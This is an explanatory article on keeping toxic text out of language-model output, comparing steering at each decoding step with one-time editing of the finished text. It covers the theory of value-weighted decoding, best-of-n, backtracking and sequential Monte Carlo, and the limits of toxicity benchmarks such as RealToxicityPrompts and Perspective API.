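# Steering a Language Model at Each Decoding Step Compared with Editing Its Output Once

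## How a model writes text, and when one can intervene

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers who want to keep toxic or otherwise harmful content out of the text can steer the model at each step or correct the finished text once. Steering can prevent an insult from being written, but it has to work from unfinished sentences and may change a lot of text that would have been harmless anyway. Correcting the finished text allows the whole text to be taken into account, but the model has stopped writing by then, so no later text can make up for a bad correction.

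Several options lie in between, such as steering only the opening words or only the steps that look risky. Comparing them requires knowing roughly how decoding works and how researchers score the result.

### From prefix to next token

At each decoding step the network takes in the prefix (the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits u into probabilities that add up to one:

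p(i) = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

A decoding rule then picks one token, the token joins the prefix, and the next step begins. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If the rule picks "all", the prefix on the second step is "So long and thanks for all", and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. On the third step the prefix ends in "all the", and a model trained on much English text will probably rank "fish" highest, since the completed phrase is the title of a Douglas Adams novel.

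Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it gives the same text every time, and that text tends to be generic and repetitive. Random sampling draws each token according to its probability, so "that" would turn up in about 8 runs out of 100. Each odd token is rare, but there are so many of them that random sampling picks one often enough to ruin a sentence. In the University of Washington's lecture slides *Large Language Models*, unrestricted sampling continues "The city of Paris is" with "accordion Tuesday gravel".

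Two adjustments reduce the chance of sampling an unlikely token. Dividing the logits by a temperature below one sharpens the distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59. Nucleus sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, and drops the rest. With a threshold of 0.9, it keeps "all", "the" and "your", which total 0.92, and drops "that".

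The simplest way to steer a model is to change these numbers. Subtracting 1 from the logit of "all" lowers its probability from 0.44 to 0.23 and raises the probability of "the" to 0.46. If the sampler then picks "the", every later step has to continue from "So long and thanks for the", and the model probably won't produce the sentence about the fish.

### What carries over from one step to the next

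A stack of layers connects the incoming tokens to the logits. Each layer represents a token in its context by a vector of numbers, the hidden state. Most current steering research works on hidden states rather than logits because of how a transformer, the standard architecture for these models, uses its computations from earlier tokens.

At every layer the model computes three further vectors from a token's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To process the newest token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the comparisons into weights with a softmax, and adds up the values in those proportions. For the token at position t, with vectors of dimension D, the result is

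Σ_i a_i v_i, where a = softmax(q_t · k_i / √D)

and i runs over the positions up to t. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them instead of computing them again. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. It is the route by which a word at position 3 can still influence a word at position 300.

Because of the cache, the two ways of steering affect later tokens differently. A change to the next-token probabilities affects them only if it changes which token the sampler picks. A change to a hidden state also alters the keys and values stored for that position in the layers above. The model uses these to compute later tokens, so the change carries forward even when the visible text is identical.

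Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, describe this as spreading vertically through the layers and horizontally into future tokens. They warn that a change repeated at every step can compound into "oversteering", which harms the quality of the text. They offer this as an intuition to support their own rival method, so experiments are still needed to measure the size of the effect.

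In its usual form, steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden state. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, write it as

h̃_t = h_t + m_t α v

where h_t is the hidden state at step t in one chosen layer, v is a steering direction of length one, and α sets the strength. The gate m_t is either 1 or 0 and decides whether step t gets the push at all. Steering at every token means m_t = 1 throughout. Selective steering sets it to 1 only where some rule says so. In brief initial steering m_t is 1 for the first token or first few tokens of the output and 0 from then on.

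### The time line of interventions

| When the intervention acts | What it has to go on | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before decoding | The prompt at most | The whole output, indirectly |
| At the first tokens | The prompt and the opening words | The opening directly, the rest through what carries over |
| At selected tokens | The prefix, the current hidden state and a rule for choosing | The next token and, through it, the rest |
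| At every token | The prefix and the current hidden state | The next token, again and again until the end |
| After each sentence | A complete sentence and everything before it | That sentence and all later ones |
| After the whole output | The complete text | The wording of any part, with no further writing by the model |

Interventions lower in the table are based on better evidence but have less influence over what the model goes on to write. For example, "People like you always" may continue with an insult or with "make my day", and nobody can tell which from those four words. An intervention at the fifth token therefore relies on a guess. A check at the end of the sentence can use the whole sentence, but removing it then means discarding text the model has already generated.

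The earliest interventions, made before the model writes anything, include filtering the training data, further training and instructions in the prompt. Belitsky and colleagues use a less familiar method. After the model processes the prompt, they alter the stored keys and values at the prompt's last position once, in every layer, and then let the model write without further intervention. Unless the change depends on the prompt, such measures apply equally to the few answers that would have been harmful and the many that would have been harmless anyway.

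Selective steering needs a signal that distinguishes risky steps from safe ones. Eshraghi and colleagues project the current hidden state onto the steering direction, which takes one dot product per token, and steer at the steps where it is furthest from the desired behaviour. A second version of their rule also tracks recent tokens, so that it steers more after a lasting drift than after a single dip. They fix the share of tokens each method may steer, so that methods with the same share differ only in which tokens they choose.

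Steering, whether at selected tokens or at every token, cannot change text the model has already written. To do that, a system must backtrack, which means deleting a stretch of text along with its stored keys and values and writing it again. Checking each sentence as it is completed is useful only if the system can rewrite the ones that fail. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) separates algorithms that pick tokens one at a time from "meta-generation" algorithms, which call the model many times. A system that rewrites failed sentences is closer to the second group than one that only steers. The amount of computation it needs depends on how often sentences fail.

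The last chance to intervene is a one-shot edit of the finished output. A person, a program or a second model reads the complete text and corrects, replaces or rewrites it. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) covers research on turning toxic sentences into neutral ones, in which researchers grade a rewrite on how much of the meaning and fluency it keeps, as well as on whether it removes the toxicity. However good the edit is, if a service displays words as the model produces them, the reader sees the original before any correction arrives.

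The term "one-shot" can be confusing here. Belitsky and colleagues use it for their method, which changes the cache once, but the model writes its entire answer after that change, as it does after brief initial steering. Both methods work only if the effect of the early change lasts, and neither intervenes again if the text turns nasty at the eightieth token. An output edit is made after the model has finished writing, so it can't influence what the model writes next, and its mistakes can't spread into later sentences. A good result for either kind of intervention is therefore not evidence that the other works. Belitsky and colleagues also tested whether their method makes small models reason step by step, not whether it keeps them civil.

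### Measuring toxicity

Most of the experiments on toxic text share one benchmark, which Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, built out of ordinary web pages. They took their definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free classifier run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw: a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Perspective gives any short text a score between 0 and 1, and the benchmark counts a text as toxic from 0.5 upwards. (The paper wavers between "above 0.5" and "0.5 or above", and the code uses the former.)

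To build the benchmark, Gehman and colleagues drew 100,000 English sentences from a corpus of pages linked on Reddit. They took 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity score range, so toxic sentences are far more common in the set than on the web. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about twelve tokens on average, as the prompt. The classifier at the time scored 21,744 prompts as toxic and 77,272 as nontoxic. The nontoxic prompts are more interesting because even they can lead a model to write toxic text. The model being tested writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, using nucleus sampling with a share of 0.9. Perspective then scores every continuation.

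Two measures summarise the scores. Take three prompts, with four continuations each instead of 25 and invented scores:

| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest | Any at 0.5 or above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.62, 0.05 | 0.62 | Yes |
| B | 0.08, 0.31, 0.12, 0.44 | 0.44 | No |
| C | 0.91, 0.15, 0.70, 0.22 | 0.91 | Yes |

The expected maximum toxicity is the average of each prompt's highest score, (0.62 + 0.44 + 0.91) / 3, or about 0.66. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, here two out of three. Both measure the worst of several attempts rather than the typical one. The average of all twelve scores is only 0.33, and three of the twelve continuations are toxic.

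Both measures therefore rise with the number of attempts. Suppose each continuation independently has a 3% chance of being toxic. The chance of at least one toxic text is then 14% in five attempts, 26% in ten and 53% in 25. A model can thus have a toxicity probability of about one half when only 3% of its output is toxic, and figures from studies with different numbers of continuations are not comparable. This affects the original paper too, because Gehman and colleagues sampled ten continuations per prompt instead of 25 for the slowest method in their comparison, which in itself tends to favour that method.

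A model that writes gibberish will also score well on toxicity. Studies of steering therefore report some measure of fluency, most often perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of T tokens it is

exp( −(1/T) Σ_t ln p(w_t | w_1 … w_{t−1}) )

or, in words, the inverse of the average probability per token, the average being a geometric one. For the two tokens "all" (0.44) and "the" (0.77) it comes to 1.7. Had the first token been "that" at 0.08 and the second still had a probability of 0.77, it would be 4.0. A sharp rise after steering usually signals damaged text. A low value proves less, because a model finds a phrase that keeps repeating easy to predict, and *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), a study of randomly chosen steering steps, accordingly counts repeated word sequences alongside perplexity.

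### The limits of toxicity scores

A toxicity score is a classifier's output, and people do not always agree with it. RealToxicityPrompts reports that three of its authors judged 100 human-written documents and agreed with the classifier Perspective 88% of the time (a correlation of 0.83). On 100 texts by the model GPT-2, agreement fell to 80% and the correlation to 0.65. Perspective was therefore less reliable on model-written text, which is what the benchmark uses it to score.

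Some of Perspective's errors follow known patterns. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool. Early versions scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found that it flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, and that it misses hatred that readers need background knowledge to recognise. A steering method that makes a model avoid certain dialects or the names of certain groups could therefore get a better score without making the text less toxic. The risk is greater where Perspective also supplied the method's training labels, because the method then learns the same errors that the test rewards. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of its input, which is ample for 20 tokens but would miss any harm that begins late in a long answer.

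Researchers also disagree about what a score of 0.5 means. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability of toxicity, because Jigsaw had calibrated the classifier. Hartmann and colleagues object that half the texts used for the calibration were toxic. If a score of 0.5 means a 50% chance of toxicity in such a set, then by Bayes' rule it means a chance of about 2% in text of which 2% is toxic, and a score of 0.9 means about 16%. This matters little when comparing two methods on the same prompts, but it undermines any claim about how often a model is toxic in ordinary use.

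Commercial classifiers also change, often without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts data with Perspective in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. Rescoring also lowered one detoxification method's expected maximum toxicity from 0.33 to 0.24, within months of its publication. A new method scored today will therefore tend to look better than an old one whose scores come from an earlier paper, even if it is no better. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore all texts in a comparison at the same time.

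That advice will soon be impossible to follow with Perspective itself. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026, as the last day of service. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts, but this fixed dataset cannot be used to score a new method's output. They also found no ready replacement. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's own data and so reflects the same concept of toxicity.

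Even a perfect toxicity classifier would measure only part of what people mean by harm, because toxicity in this sense means rudeness. Hate speech, which targets people for characteristics such as religion or origin, is a different category and can be polite, as can dangerous advice. Polite instructions for making a poison would probably score close to zero, while a friendly message full of swearing might well score above 0.5. Low toxicity scores are therefore weak evidence that a steering method would stop a model from helping with a dangerous request.

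## Theory: what step-by-step control and whole-output correction each achieve

Even if a classifier scored every finished text correctly, developers would have to decide what they want from a steered model. "No toxic text" is too weak a goal on its own, because a model that answers every prompt with "Thank you" meets it. Developers also want the output to stay close to what the original model would have written.

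Most of the theory measures that closeness by KL divergence. If p(y) is the original model's probability of writing the whole output y, and q(y) is the steered model's, then

KL(q‖p) = Σ_y q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) )

The sum is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as q favours texts that p would rarely write. The goal is to find the q with the highest value of

(average score under q) − β · KL(q‖p)

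where β is the price of drifting away from the original model. The problem has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write as

q*(y) = p(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Here r(y) is the score of the complete output, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. With this q*, the quantity to maximise becomes β ln Z − β · KL(q‖q*), which is largest when q equals q*. The ideal steered model therefore multiplies each original probability by a weight, w(y) = exp(r(y)/β), that depends only on the finished text's score, and divides by Z. If harmless texts score 1, toxic ones score 0 and β is very small, the toxic texts have almost no probability, while the harmless ones stay as likely relative to one another as they were in the original model.

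One way to produce this limiting case is to have the model write a whole output, discard it if it is toxic, and repeat until one passes. This requires judging only finished outputs, but it can be very slow. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, where c is forbidden. A 20-letter output passes with probability (2/3)^20, or about once in 3,300 attempts, and each additional letter multiplies the expected number of attempts by 1.5. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, any method that can score only finished outputs is similarly slow.

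### Weighting each token by its future

Choosing only between a and b at every step would solve the toy problem in one pass. The general version needs a value function V, which gives each prefix the average weight w(y) of the finished outputs that the original model would produce from it. If harmless outputs have weight 1 and toxic outputs have weight 0, V is the probability that the finished text will be harmless.

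The per-step rule follows from q* in two moves. Under q*, the probability that an output begins with y_1…y_t is the sum of p(y)w(y)/Z over all outputs that begin that way, which equals p(y_1…y_t) · V(y_1…y_t) / Z. Dividing this by the same expression for the prefix one token shorter gives the probability of the next token:

q*(y_t | y_1…y_{t−1}) = p(y_t | y_1…y_{t−1}) · V(y_1…y_t) / V(y_1…y_{t−1})

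The rule multiplies each candidate token's original probability by V, the value of the prefix it would create, then rescales the results to add up to one. This is equivalent to adding ln V to each token's logit. If we multiply the formula over all steps, the V in each step's numerator cancels the V in the next step's denominator. The only V terms left are the weight of the finished text and a constant, so the steps together reproduce q* exactly.

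### A two-token example

Suppose a model's output has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. The second is toxic with probability 0.1 after A and 0.8 after B. A might stand for "I disagree" and B for "You are such a".

The original model writes a harmless text with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If a developer discards toxic outputs and tries again, 0.54/0.62, or 87.1%, of the accepted outputs begin with A, and each accepted output takes 1/0.62, or 1.61, full generations on average. The per-step rule multiplies 0.6 by 0.9 and 0.4 by 0.2, which gives 0.54 and 0.08. Dividing 0.54 by their sum gives A the same 87.1% probability, but the rule needs only one generation.

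| Method | Begins with A | Toxic | KL divergence | Generations per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 38% | 0 | 1 |
| Discard toxic outputs and regenerate | 87.1% | 0% | 0.48 | 1.61 |
| Weight each token by its exact value | 87.1% | 0% | 0.48 | 1 |
| Block or replace only the toxic last token | 60% | 0% | 0.71 | 1 |

Blocking the toxic token during decoding and replacing it afterwards produce the same distribution of outputs here, provided the replacement follows the model's own probabilities for harmless endings. Neither method changes the first token, so 40% of outputs still begin with B instead of 12.9%. All the outputs are harmless, but after B the model would have chosen a harmless ending only one time in five. Both methods therefore often force an ending that the model would rarely have written, which is why the KL divergence is higher.

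In an English example, Rohatgi and colleagues asked the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B for a one-sentence story without the letter "e". Without constraints on its decoding, the model complied in 6 of 10,000 outputs. When they banned every token containing an "e" at each step, it wrote about a party and someone who "wants to buy two hamburgars". Once it had written "hamburg", it had no good way to continue. A writer aware of the ban would have chosen a different food.

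Correction after the fact can be less local, because an editor who rewrites the entire text can change its opening. Discarding a finished text and starting again is also a correction after the fact, and it matches the target exactly. The timing of a correction matters less than whether the method can still revise the first choice.

The 87.1% figure comes from the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that removes all toxic outputs, but it is not the right answer in every sense. If B were the name of a group that people often insult, this ideal filter would cut outputs that mention the group from 40% to 13%, while a local correction would keep the mentions and change only what follows them. Some developers might well prefer the local correction.

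### Where the values come from

Computing V exactly means adding up every possible continuation, which is infeasible with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, so a second network estimates it. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, call this network a prefix scorer and describe two ways to train it. The first, also used in FUDGE, an earlier method by Yang and Klein, has the original model finish many texts, scores them, and trains the network to predict the final score from every prefix. The second uses the fact that the value of a prefix equals the average value of the prefixes one token longer, weighted by the original model's probabilities. The network learns to satisfy that equation at each step and to match the true score at the end, so it can learn from texts that the original model did not write.

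Their rule differs slightly from the exact one. Mudgal and colleagues define the value as the plain average of the score r, and they choose the next token with probability proportional to

p(y_t | y_1…y_{t−1}) · exp( λ · V(y_1…y_t) )

where λ plays the part of 1/β. They prove that this is the best policy for a goal that charges for KL divergence separately at each token, and they call that goal "more restrictive" than the one for whole outputs. The exponential of an average is not the average of an exponential, so the two rules disagree about risky prefixes. In the A/B example, with scores of 1 and 0 and λ = 5, controlled decoding picks A 98.0% of the time, while the ideal distribution for whole outputs with β = 1/5 has A at 86.8%. Controlled decoding leaves 0.1% of outputs toxic instead of 0.4%, for a KL divergence of 0.55 instead of 0.45. As λ grows, it stops writing B altogether, although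 a fifth of the B texts were harmless.

### Best-of-n and its blockwise form

Discarding and regenerating has no fixed limit on the number of attempts, whereas best-of-n selection draws n complete outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. In the A/B example with n = 4, all four outputs are toxic with probability 0.38⁴, or 2.1%. Otherwise, the method returns a harmless text.

For years researchers took the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model to be exactly ln(n) − (n−1)/n. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. In their example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 is the better answer. Selection can at most return 1 every time, which gives a divergence of ln 2 (about 0.69), but the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the A/B example, the actual divergence is 0.39 for n = 4, compared with 0.64 from the formula, and 0.48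 for n = 100, compared with 3.6. The formula is accurate only if the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n attempts. Beirami and colleagues also show that an output chosen by best-of-n beats one from the original model at most n/(n+1) of the time, or 80% for n = 4.

Best-of-n has to finish all n texts before it can show any of them. Mudgal and colleagues therefore propose a blockwise form. The model writes K candidate continuations of M tokens each, the prefix scorer picks the one with the highest value, and the model continues from there. If a block is as long as the whole output, this is best-of-n. If a block is a single token, it is a kind of per-step control. The bound on KL divergence now applies once per block:

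KL ≤ ( ln(K) − (K−1)/K ) · ⌈L/M⌉

for an output of L tokens. With four candidates and blocks of five tokens, a text of 20 tokens can drift by up to 2.5, four times the limit for best-of-4. In return, the blockwise form reached the same reward as best-of-n in their experiments with up to ten times fewer candidates, and a service can display each block as soon as the scorer has chosen it.

Unlike best-of-n, blockwise selection depends on value estimates because it must score unfinished text at the end of each block. It also always picks the top candidate, whereas the target requires choosing in proportion. In the A/B example, with one-token blocks and exact values, it picks A unless every candidate is B. It therefore picks A 84% of the time with two candidates and 97.4% with four, already well past the target.

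### How a small error grows

All of these calculations assumed exact values. In the A/B example, if the estimate for B is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the share of A falls from 87.1% to 77.1%. If the estimator gives A and B the same value, the share is 60%, the same as with no control over the first token. Errors that scale all candidates' values by the same factor do no harm. Halving both values, to 0.45 and 0.1, leaves the share at 87.1% because the rule rescales the results.

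The rescaling also explains why errors can build up. With exact values, the rule divides at each step by a total equal to the value of the current prefix, so the V's cancel along the whole text. With estimated values, that total may differ from the estimate for the current prefix. Each step then leaves a small factor, and these factors multiply.

Rohatgi and colleagues demonstrate this with their three letters. If the estimate is perfect except that it is 10% too high for any prefix ending in "a", the rule still never writes a "c", but it picks "a" with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. In 100 letters that makes about two extra a's, which ordinary chance variation would hide. In 10,000 letters it makes about 240, well above the chance variation of around 50. The total variation distance between the rule's output distribution and the target, which is the largest difference in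 the probability they give to any event, is roughly 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. When they replaced this artificial value function with a trained one, the per-step rule again strayed from the target, and the advantage of a method with backtracking grew with length.

Such an error would not show up in a toxicity score, since none of the outputs contains the forbidden letter. Similarly, a value function that slightly underrates a dialect at every word could remove that dialect from long texts while the toxicity scores stay excellent.

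A late estimate can be worse than a slightly wrong one. In another example by Rohatgi and colleagues, the value function is exactly right but one token behind. Because it has not yet taken the next token into account, it gives every candidate for that token the same value, and the rule has no effect. Similarly, a detector that recognises an insult only after it has been written is of no use to a method that cannot go back and remove it.

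Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors do not accumulate if the estimate is consistent, meaning that the value of each prefix equals the average value of its continuations. The estimate is then the exact value function of a slightly different goal, so the cancellation works again, and the final error is no larger than the difference between the two goals. The ratio of the probabilities that two language models give to a prefix is automatically consistent. A network trained by regression on final scores usually is not, although the second training method of Mudgal and colleagues encourages consistency.

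### Deleting tokens and trying again

Later steps can sometimes make up for an early mistake. "People like you always" can still end in "make my day", and a steered model may well produce that ending. But sometimes the cause of an error comes before the point where the error appears. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) examines prefixes after which a trained model had got the next token wrong. Sampling again from the same prefix gave a correct completion 33% of the time. Deleting one token first raised this to 37%, deleting four to 59%, and deleting eight to 79%.

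Rohatgi and colleagues build deletion into the per-step rule. At each move their algorithm either adds a token, with a weight equal to its probability times the estimated value of the new prefix, or deletes the last token, with a weight equal to the estimated value of the current prefix. If a prefix looked better than its continuations turn out to be, deletion becomes the more likely move. (The algorithm also stands still half the time, for technical reasons.)

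Suppose that, in the A/B example, the estimator wrongly gives B the same value as A, 0.9. After B, the harmless ending has a weight of 0.2 and deletion has a weight of 0.9, so the algorithm deletes B 82% of the time. After A, the two weights are equal. If the algorithm stops at the first complete text, 80% of its outputs begin with A. If it continues for long enough, the share of complete texts that begin with A approaches 87.1%, even though the estimate for B never improves. The proof requires that the algorithm use the true score for finished texts and that its estimates never be off by more than a fixed factor.

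Backtracking takes time because, when the values are exact, the algorithm gives equal weight to going forward and going back. It therefore wanders, and the number of moves it needs grows at least as fast as the square of the length. Rohatgi and colleagues measured how long this takes on strings of brackets, where every bracket must close in the right order. They trained a small model mostly on square brackets and then gave it 16 round ones to complete.

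| Method | Correct completions | Distinct correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Per-step rule with a learned value function | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 candidates at every token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Backtracking | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| Backtracking with fewer reversals | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

The per-step rule accounts for most of the improvement over the original model and adds no steps. Picking the best of eight at every token is the most accurate, but it keeps producing the same few answers. The last row shows a variant that tends to continue in its current direction and is much faster than plain backtracking. But in a second test, on 12 openings, its outputs matched the target distribution no better than those of the per-step rule, while plain backtracking came closer on all 12.

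On one of these prefixes, the per-step rule often made its first unrecoverable mistake between the fourth and eighth of 17 tokens. The estimated value dropped soon afterwards, well before the end, so a method able to backtrack could have used the drop as a warning. Brackets are a harsh test, though, because one wrong token can make a valid ending impossible. An English sentence can usually still be completed acceptably after a bad token, so these figures probably overstate how much toxicity control would gain from backtracking.

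### Many drafts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods older than language models, keeps several drafts going in parallel and never deletes a token. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, apply it with learned value functions, which they call twist functions. Each round has three operations:

1. Every draft (a "particle") gets one more token, in the simplest version straight from the original model.
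2. Each draft receives a weight, the estimated value of the new prefix divided by that of the old one.
3. The algorithm draws a new set of drafts from the current ones in proportion to the weights, so it copies promising drafts and drops poor ones.

At the last token, the true score of the finished text replaces the estimate. The earlier estimates then cancel across the whole text, as exact values do in the per-step rule, so the total weight depends only on the true score. With enough drafts, the result is therefore right even if the earlier estimates are poor.

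Suppose we sample 1,000 drafts of the A/B text, 600 with A and 400 with B, and the estimator cannot tell the two groups apart. Resampling after the first token then changes nothing on average. Once the drafts are complete, about 540 of the A drafts and 80 of the B drafts are harmless, and the final weights remove the rest, which brings the share of A to 87.1%. Local blocking got this case wrong because it forced each draft separately to a harmless ending. Here the drafts are weighted against one another, so resampling can replace a toxic B draft with a copy of a harmless A draft.

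With frequent resampling, every draft can end up descended from the few drafts that had high weights early on. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) describes the usual precaution of resampling only when the effective number of drafts falls below a threshold. This number is one divided by the sum of the squared normalised weights. With correct values of 0.9 and 0.2, it is 766 for the 1,000 drafts above after the first token, so many implementations would not resample yet. The same paper restores variety by proposing changes to the drafts and accepting them with a suitable probability.

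How many drafts are enough? Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove an upper limit on the total variation distance from the target:

error ≤ √( H² · C · (D + 1) / N )

N is the number of drafts and H the length. C is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any single token, and D measures the error of the value function. To keep the guarantee constant, a text twice as long needs four times as many drafts. The guarantee is also very conservative. With perfect values, C = 2 and 20 tokens, it ensures an error below 0.1 only from 80,000 drafts upwards. But part of the dependence on length is real. Even with perfect values, the standard algorithm needs a number of drafts that grows at least with the square root of the length, whereas the per-step rule would be exact with a single draft. This is because the standard algorithm has the original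 model pick each token and uses the values only afterwards. Golowich and colleagues fix this by accepting or rejecting each new token according to its value. They also show that with imperfect values, no method of this kind can use a fixed number of drafts for texts of every length unless it looks ahead.

In their experiments, 32 drafts were often enough to help. On most of 500 mathematics problems, sequential Monte Carlo with 32 drafts did at least as well as best-of-32. In another test, they asked the model Qwen3-0.6B for a short story and used value functions that, early in the text, overrated other styles, such as a news article. The target was the model's ordinary output, so exact values would have changed nothing. The larger the error in the value function, the further the output strayed from the target, as the theory predicts. But on the ten mathematics problems where they varied the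 value function, less accurate estimates often gave more correct answers. They suspect that exaggerated values eliminate more of the bad drafts. Some correct solutions are lost too, but one is enough to answer a mathematics problem.

Detoxification may well be similar. A value function that overestimates the risk of toxicity could produce the lowest toxicity scores and still suppress a lot of harmless text. An experimenter would notice this only by measuring how far the harmless outputs have moved from the original model's.

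## Measurements of where harmful content begins

How early a system has to intervene depends on where harmful text begins. Steering the first few words of an answer may be enough if the harm starts there, but if it can start anywhere, the system has to check every word or correct the text afterwards. In the bracket experiment, researchers could tell exactly when a mistake became unrecoverable. English has no rule that identifies this point, so they have to estimate it from toxicity scores, labelled datasets and comparisons between models.

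### Toxic, nontoxic and absent prompts

The best-known figures date from 2020, when Gehman and colleagues ran RealToxicityPrompts on five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. They also had each model write without a prompt, starting only from the marker that opens a text. GPT-2 gave these results over 25 texts:

| Prompt | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 33% |
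| Nontoxic | 0.51 | 48% |
| Toxic | 0.75 | 88% |

The other four models had toxicity probabilities between 44% and 60% after nontoxic prompts, and between 82% and 90% after toxic ones.

If the unprompted texts are independent, a 33% chance of at least one toxic text in 25 means that about 1.6% of them are toxic. Steering all of them would alter about 60 harmless texts for every toxic one. The texts all start from the same empty prompt, so any toxicity must arise during generation, and a filter on prompts can't catch it.

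Gehman and colleagues measured how the highest toxicity score rises with the number of texts a model generates. They generated 10,000 unprompted texts per model, drew n of them at random, noted the highest score, and repeated the draw 1,000 times for each n. For GPT-2, the average highest score was 0.44 for 25 texts and 0.65 for 100. All five models passed 0.5 within 100 texts, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000. A service that generates millions of texts would therefore produce some very toxic ones even if users never tried to elicit them.

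In the study, 327 prompts led every model, including the detoxified ones, to write at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or to break off inside a set phrase, such as "full of". Blocking a list of swear words and slurs lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability after nontoxic prompts only from 48% to 43%, so most of the toxicity did not depend on the listed words.

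Newer models do better if their developers have trained them to follow instructions. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared such "Instruct" versions with the corresponding base models:

| Model | Toxicity probability, nontoxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.6% | 62.8% |
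| Mistral 7B | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 4.7% | 79.3% |

These percentages are presumably shares of prompts. Zhang and colleagues describe them as average toxicity scores, but they can't be, because 98.8% would exceed the average highest score reported for the same model, 0.84. The percentages can safely be compared with each other, but not with those from 2020.

Instruction-tuned models still often produce toxic text when given harder prompts. With prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups, *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that 34% to 40% of responses from four such models were toxic. Later training can also undo some of the improvement. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, tested models that developers had retrained to write out their reasoning before answering. On 1,200 toxic prompts, the average toxicity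 score was 18% for the instruction-tuned originals, 42% after fine-tuning on worked reasoning and 31% after reinforcement learning. An instruction to avoid toxic language lowered the originals' score to 13%, but the fine-tuned models still scored 41%. Kini and colleagues scored only the final answers, so their figures can't be used to tell whether toxic content began in the reasoning.

Models also produce harmful content other than toxic language. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers to 16% of 1,725 prompts from WildGuard, a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, and to 53% of 1,000 prompts from S-Eval, another safety benchmark. All of these newer figures come from small open models, which are much less capable than the best current systems.

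### Two ways to locate harm

A score for the finished text does not give the position of the harm. Prefix scanning looks for it by scoring the first token, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. The onset is the first position t at which

φ(y_1…y_t) > τ

where φ is the toxicity classifier and τ a chosen threshold. Leave-one-out attribution instead removes one token at a time from the text y and scores what remains. The drop in the score,

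Δ_i = φ(y) − φ(y without token i)

measures how much token i contributes, and the token with the largest drop is the main suspect.

Take the mild insult "What a donkey you are", with each word as one token and invented scores:

| Token | Score of the text up to here | Score of the sentence without this token | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| a | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| donkey | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
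| you | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| are | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

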